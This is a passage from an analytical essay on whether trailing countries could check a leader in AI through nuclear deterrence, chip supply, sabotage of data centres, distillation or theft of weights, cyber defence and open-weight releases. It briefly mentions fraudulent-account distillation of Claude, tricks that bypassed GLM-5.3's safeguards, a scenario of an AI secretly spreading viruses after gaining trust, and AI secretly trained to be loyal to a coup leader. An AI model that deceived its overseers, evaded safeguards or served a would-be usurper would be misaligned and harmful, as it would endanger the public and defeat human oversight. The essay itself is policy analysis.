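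Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had usually estimated. A follower that learned the algorithms could therefore train a strong model without the largest data centres. However, Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to discover algorithms.

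Compounding would weaken some checks more than others, because only some depend on how good the follower's own AI is.

| Check | Needs AI close to the leader's? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | No | The leader can destroy the weapons or stop the missiles |
| Cutting off chips | No | The leader has enough chips or can make its own |
| Sabotaging data centres | No | The follower acts too late |
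| Copying | Partly | The leader keeps its best model secret |
| Countermeasures | Partly | The leader finds new attacks faster than others can fix weaknesses |
| Published weights | Yes | Newer models make them obsolete |
| Costly occupation | No | Machines replace the people a ruler needs |

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear missile can destroy a city even if the country it hits has better AI. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will remove this threat. AI might help the leading country find launchers, disrupt its enemy's command or intercept missiles. But submarines are hard to detect in the deep ocean, and a threatened nuclear state could add decoys or build more warheads.

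A trailing country may not be able to rely on nuclear weapons to check the leader, although the leader would have to stop almost every warhead. If 200 warheads could reach the leader and it can stop 99 per cent of them, two still get through. A leader that gained many years' worth of military technology in one year might do better than that, and its rival might not learn of the new weapons in time to respond.

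Nuclear weapons deter only some of the ways a leader in AI could gain power. A government would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war because a rival's economy was growing too fast or its companies were taking over foreign markets. A leader could therefore gain a great deal without provoking a credible nuclear threat. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so most others would depend on an ally's promise to defend them.

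### The supply of chips

Followers and third countries can also threaten what the leader needs to make AI. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips in Taiwan, within range of Chinese missiles. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips, and China refines most of the rare-earth metals used in electronics.

Losing access to new chips would hurt a leader quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If this growth has gone on long enough, about half of the world's capacity is less than nine months old. Nine months after losing access, a leader would have only about half the computing power it had expected.

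A war over Taiwan would stop new chips from reaching almost everyone, but the leader would still have the chips it already owned. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so a war could leave the United States with a larger advantage than if trade had continued. The threat of cutting off Taiwan's chips is more useful before a leader has pulled ahead, and it weakens as TSMC and others build factories in America.

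### Sabotaging data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked.

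Each state would spy on its rivals' AI projects. If a project seemed likely to give one state dominance, the others could secretly corrupt its training runs, then hack the power plants or cooling systems that its data centres rely on, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position. They want governments to make clear to one another how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities.

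A trailing country doesn't need equally good AI to damage a data centre, because data centres are large, can't move, and need a great deal of electricity. A threat of sabotage is also easier to believe than a threat of nuclear attack, because sabotage kills far fewer people.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison between nuclear deterrence and sabotage of a rival's AI development. Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack that both sides would recognise. Sabotage has to come before the rival gains its advantage, which makes it more like preventive war. The saboteur must decide how much progress is too much, and its target may be another nuclear power that would retaliate.

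Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that spies could miss a breakthrough or report one that never happened, just as American intelligence misjudged the first Soviet bomb. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require perfectly clear thresholds. That is true of threats to punish, but a state that has to act before a rival's breakthrough needs to know roughly when it will come.

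By Kaplan's figures, about 100,000 chips of the kind common in 2024, running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. A saboteur would have to find and disable every site of that size, including any in allied countries. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere, or what the researchers know. Sabotage could delay a project for months, which might be enough for a close follower to catch up. But if returns were compounding, a late delay would leave much of the gap in place, as in Sytsma's simulation.

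### Copying through distillation and theft

Distillation is the cheapest way to copy an AI model. A follower sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

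Distillation works only on models that the follower can query. A company that used its best model only for its own research would give followers nothing to distill, and its reason to do this would be strongest when the model was speeding up that research most. But it would give up the revenue from selling access, which is Christiano's objection to secret projects. Distillation is therefore a much weaker check on a leader that can do without customers.

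Stealing the leader's model weights could work even where distillation fails. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives, and a thief who has them can run the model at once. By contrast, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors after its spies obtained the American bomb design. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to attack an AI company and concludes that companies could not yet stop the most capable states from stealing their weights.

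A stolen model fully matches the leader's only on the day of the theft, because the leader continues to improve. To keep up, the thief must steal again or learn to make equal progress. If AI does the research, progress also depends on how many copies of the model each side can run. With the present division of computing power, China could run about one copy of a stolen American model for every seven in the United States.

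Chip controls are meant to keep it that way. On 19 November 2026 a US rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely. Moonshot's latest model would then have longer to fall behind before being replaced, which could add six months or more to the company's lag just before each release.

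So far, limited computing power has not kept Chinese companies far behind. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes Moonshot as competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI using "far, far fewer resources". Moonshot may have depended partly on distillation and on rented foreign chips, so its record is a poor guide to how it would perform without them.

### Defending with weaker models

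A follower may not need the best AI to protect itself, because once someone fixes a software flaw, even a stronger model can't exploit it. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, note that the defenders' head start lasted about five months. GLM-5.3 then gave similar abilities to anyone, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

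In this case the leader shared its advantage with defenders. A leader that intended to attack would keep the software flaws it found secret, and followers would have to search for them with weaker models. Followers could still find many of these flaws by checking the code for longer, but they might miss the few that mattered most.

Fixing flaws also takes time, and publishing a fix shows attackers where to look. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 analyzed fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and found how to attack six versions of it, for about $1,000 each. In October 2026 defenders faced so many new vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the strain on security teams shows the system is working, as more people and money go into repairs. Britain's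 National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in attacks that autumn but said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, according to CyberScoop (November 2026).

That is encouraging evidence about criminals who use widely available models. It is weaker evidence about a leader whose model is far better than anyone else's, because attacks made with such a model could be new.

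Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the broadest case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He responds to a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which an AI secretly spreads engineered viruses and kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that because medicine in the scenario is by then far beyond today's, people should also be able to filter and disinfect indoor air, detect new viruses early and produce vaccines quickly.

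Buterin expects defenders to win in cybersecurity in the long run, because AI can find and remove bugs before a program is released. AI running on people's own devices could also warn them when another AI is trying to manipulate them. He still thinks slower AI progress would be safer, because it would leave more time to build these defenses.

Buterin's argument shows that one can't assume an attacker's technology will improve while everyone else's stands still. But a defence also has to be put in place after it is invented. Governments would have to install air filters in millions of buildings, while an attacker would need to make only enough of a virus to start it spreading. In the scenario, people also trust the AI with much of the economy and the armed forces before it attacks. His defences would help against such an AI only if people had decided to keep them out of its control while it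 still seemed friendly.

### Publishing the weights

The leader cannot take a published model back from its followers. AISI points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, people can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on private computers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries to mean that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from people who would misuse them. For the same reason, a leader can't stop weaker countries and companies from using published models for research or defence.

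In this respect weights resemble published ciphers, but a cipher that was strong in 2001 can still protect a message today, while released weights fall behind as the leader's models improve. With task length doubling every 3.6 months, a model that matched the leader's on its release day would, a year later, manage tasks only a tenth as long as the leader's newest model could. Ciphers also run on any phone, while the largest open-weight models need expensive servers, and a follower that wants to run thousands of copies needs a data centre.

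Followers can improve a published model by training it further, but they rarely get everything that went into making it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none fully described its training data. Most followers therefore depend on a few companies, mainly Chinese, to publish the next model. Those companies may stop if they take the lead, or if their government decides the weights are too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

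People have sometimes overestimated how long a leader could keep its advantage. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Epoch's later estimate was at the bottom of that range, and part of AISI's was below it.

### Ruling without soldiers and officials

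Guerrillas have made occupations hard to sustain by killing soldiers, hiding among people the occupier needs, and fighting on until voters in the occupier's home country lose patience. AI and robots could weaken all three methods. A government that sent machines would have fewer deaths to justify to voters. If machines also did the inhabitants' work, it would not need their labour or taxes. AI could also listen to conversations in every local language and track millions of people, giving a mechanised army the knowledge that Lyall and Wilson found such armies lacked.

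Rulers also need the cooperation of their own people. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet officials failed partly because soldiers would not attack the crowd defending the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check if it replaced soldiers and officials and obeyed a single leader. The danger would be greater if someone had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to them, or if only a small group controlled the most capable systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes, so replacing that work with AI would weaken citizens' influence even without a coup and even if nobody planned it.

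These arguments depend on having enough machines to control a country, and the machines must be able to patrol streets, search houses and repair one another. Models that write software can't do this work, and building millions of robots would take much longer than training a model. Until those robots exist, an occupier would still need people to patrol and search. Resistance fighters can use cheap technology too, like the rebels in Myanmar, who led in drones for a few years. An outside sponsor could also give such fighters better AI along with weapons.

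A leader with enough robots might also have less reason to rule foreign populations. If it needed neither their labor nor their taxes, it could take only the territory or minerals it wanted and guard them with machines. Local resistance to being governed would then do the leader little harm.
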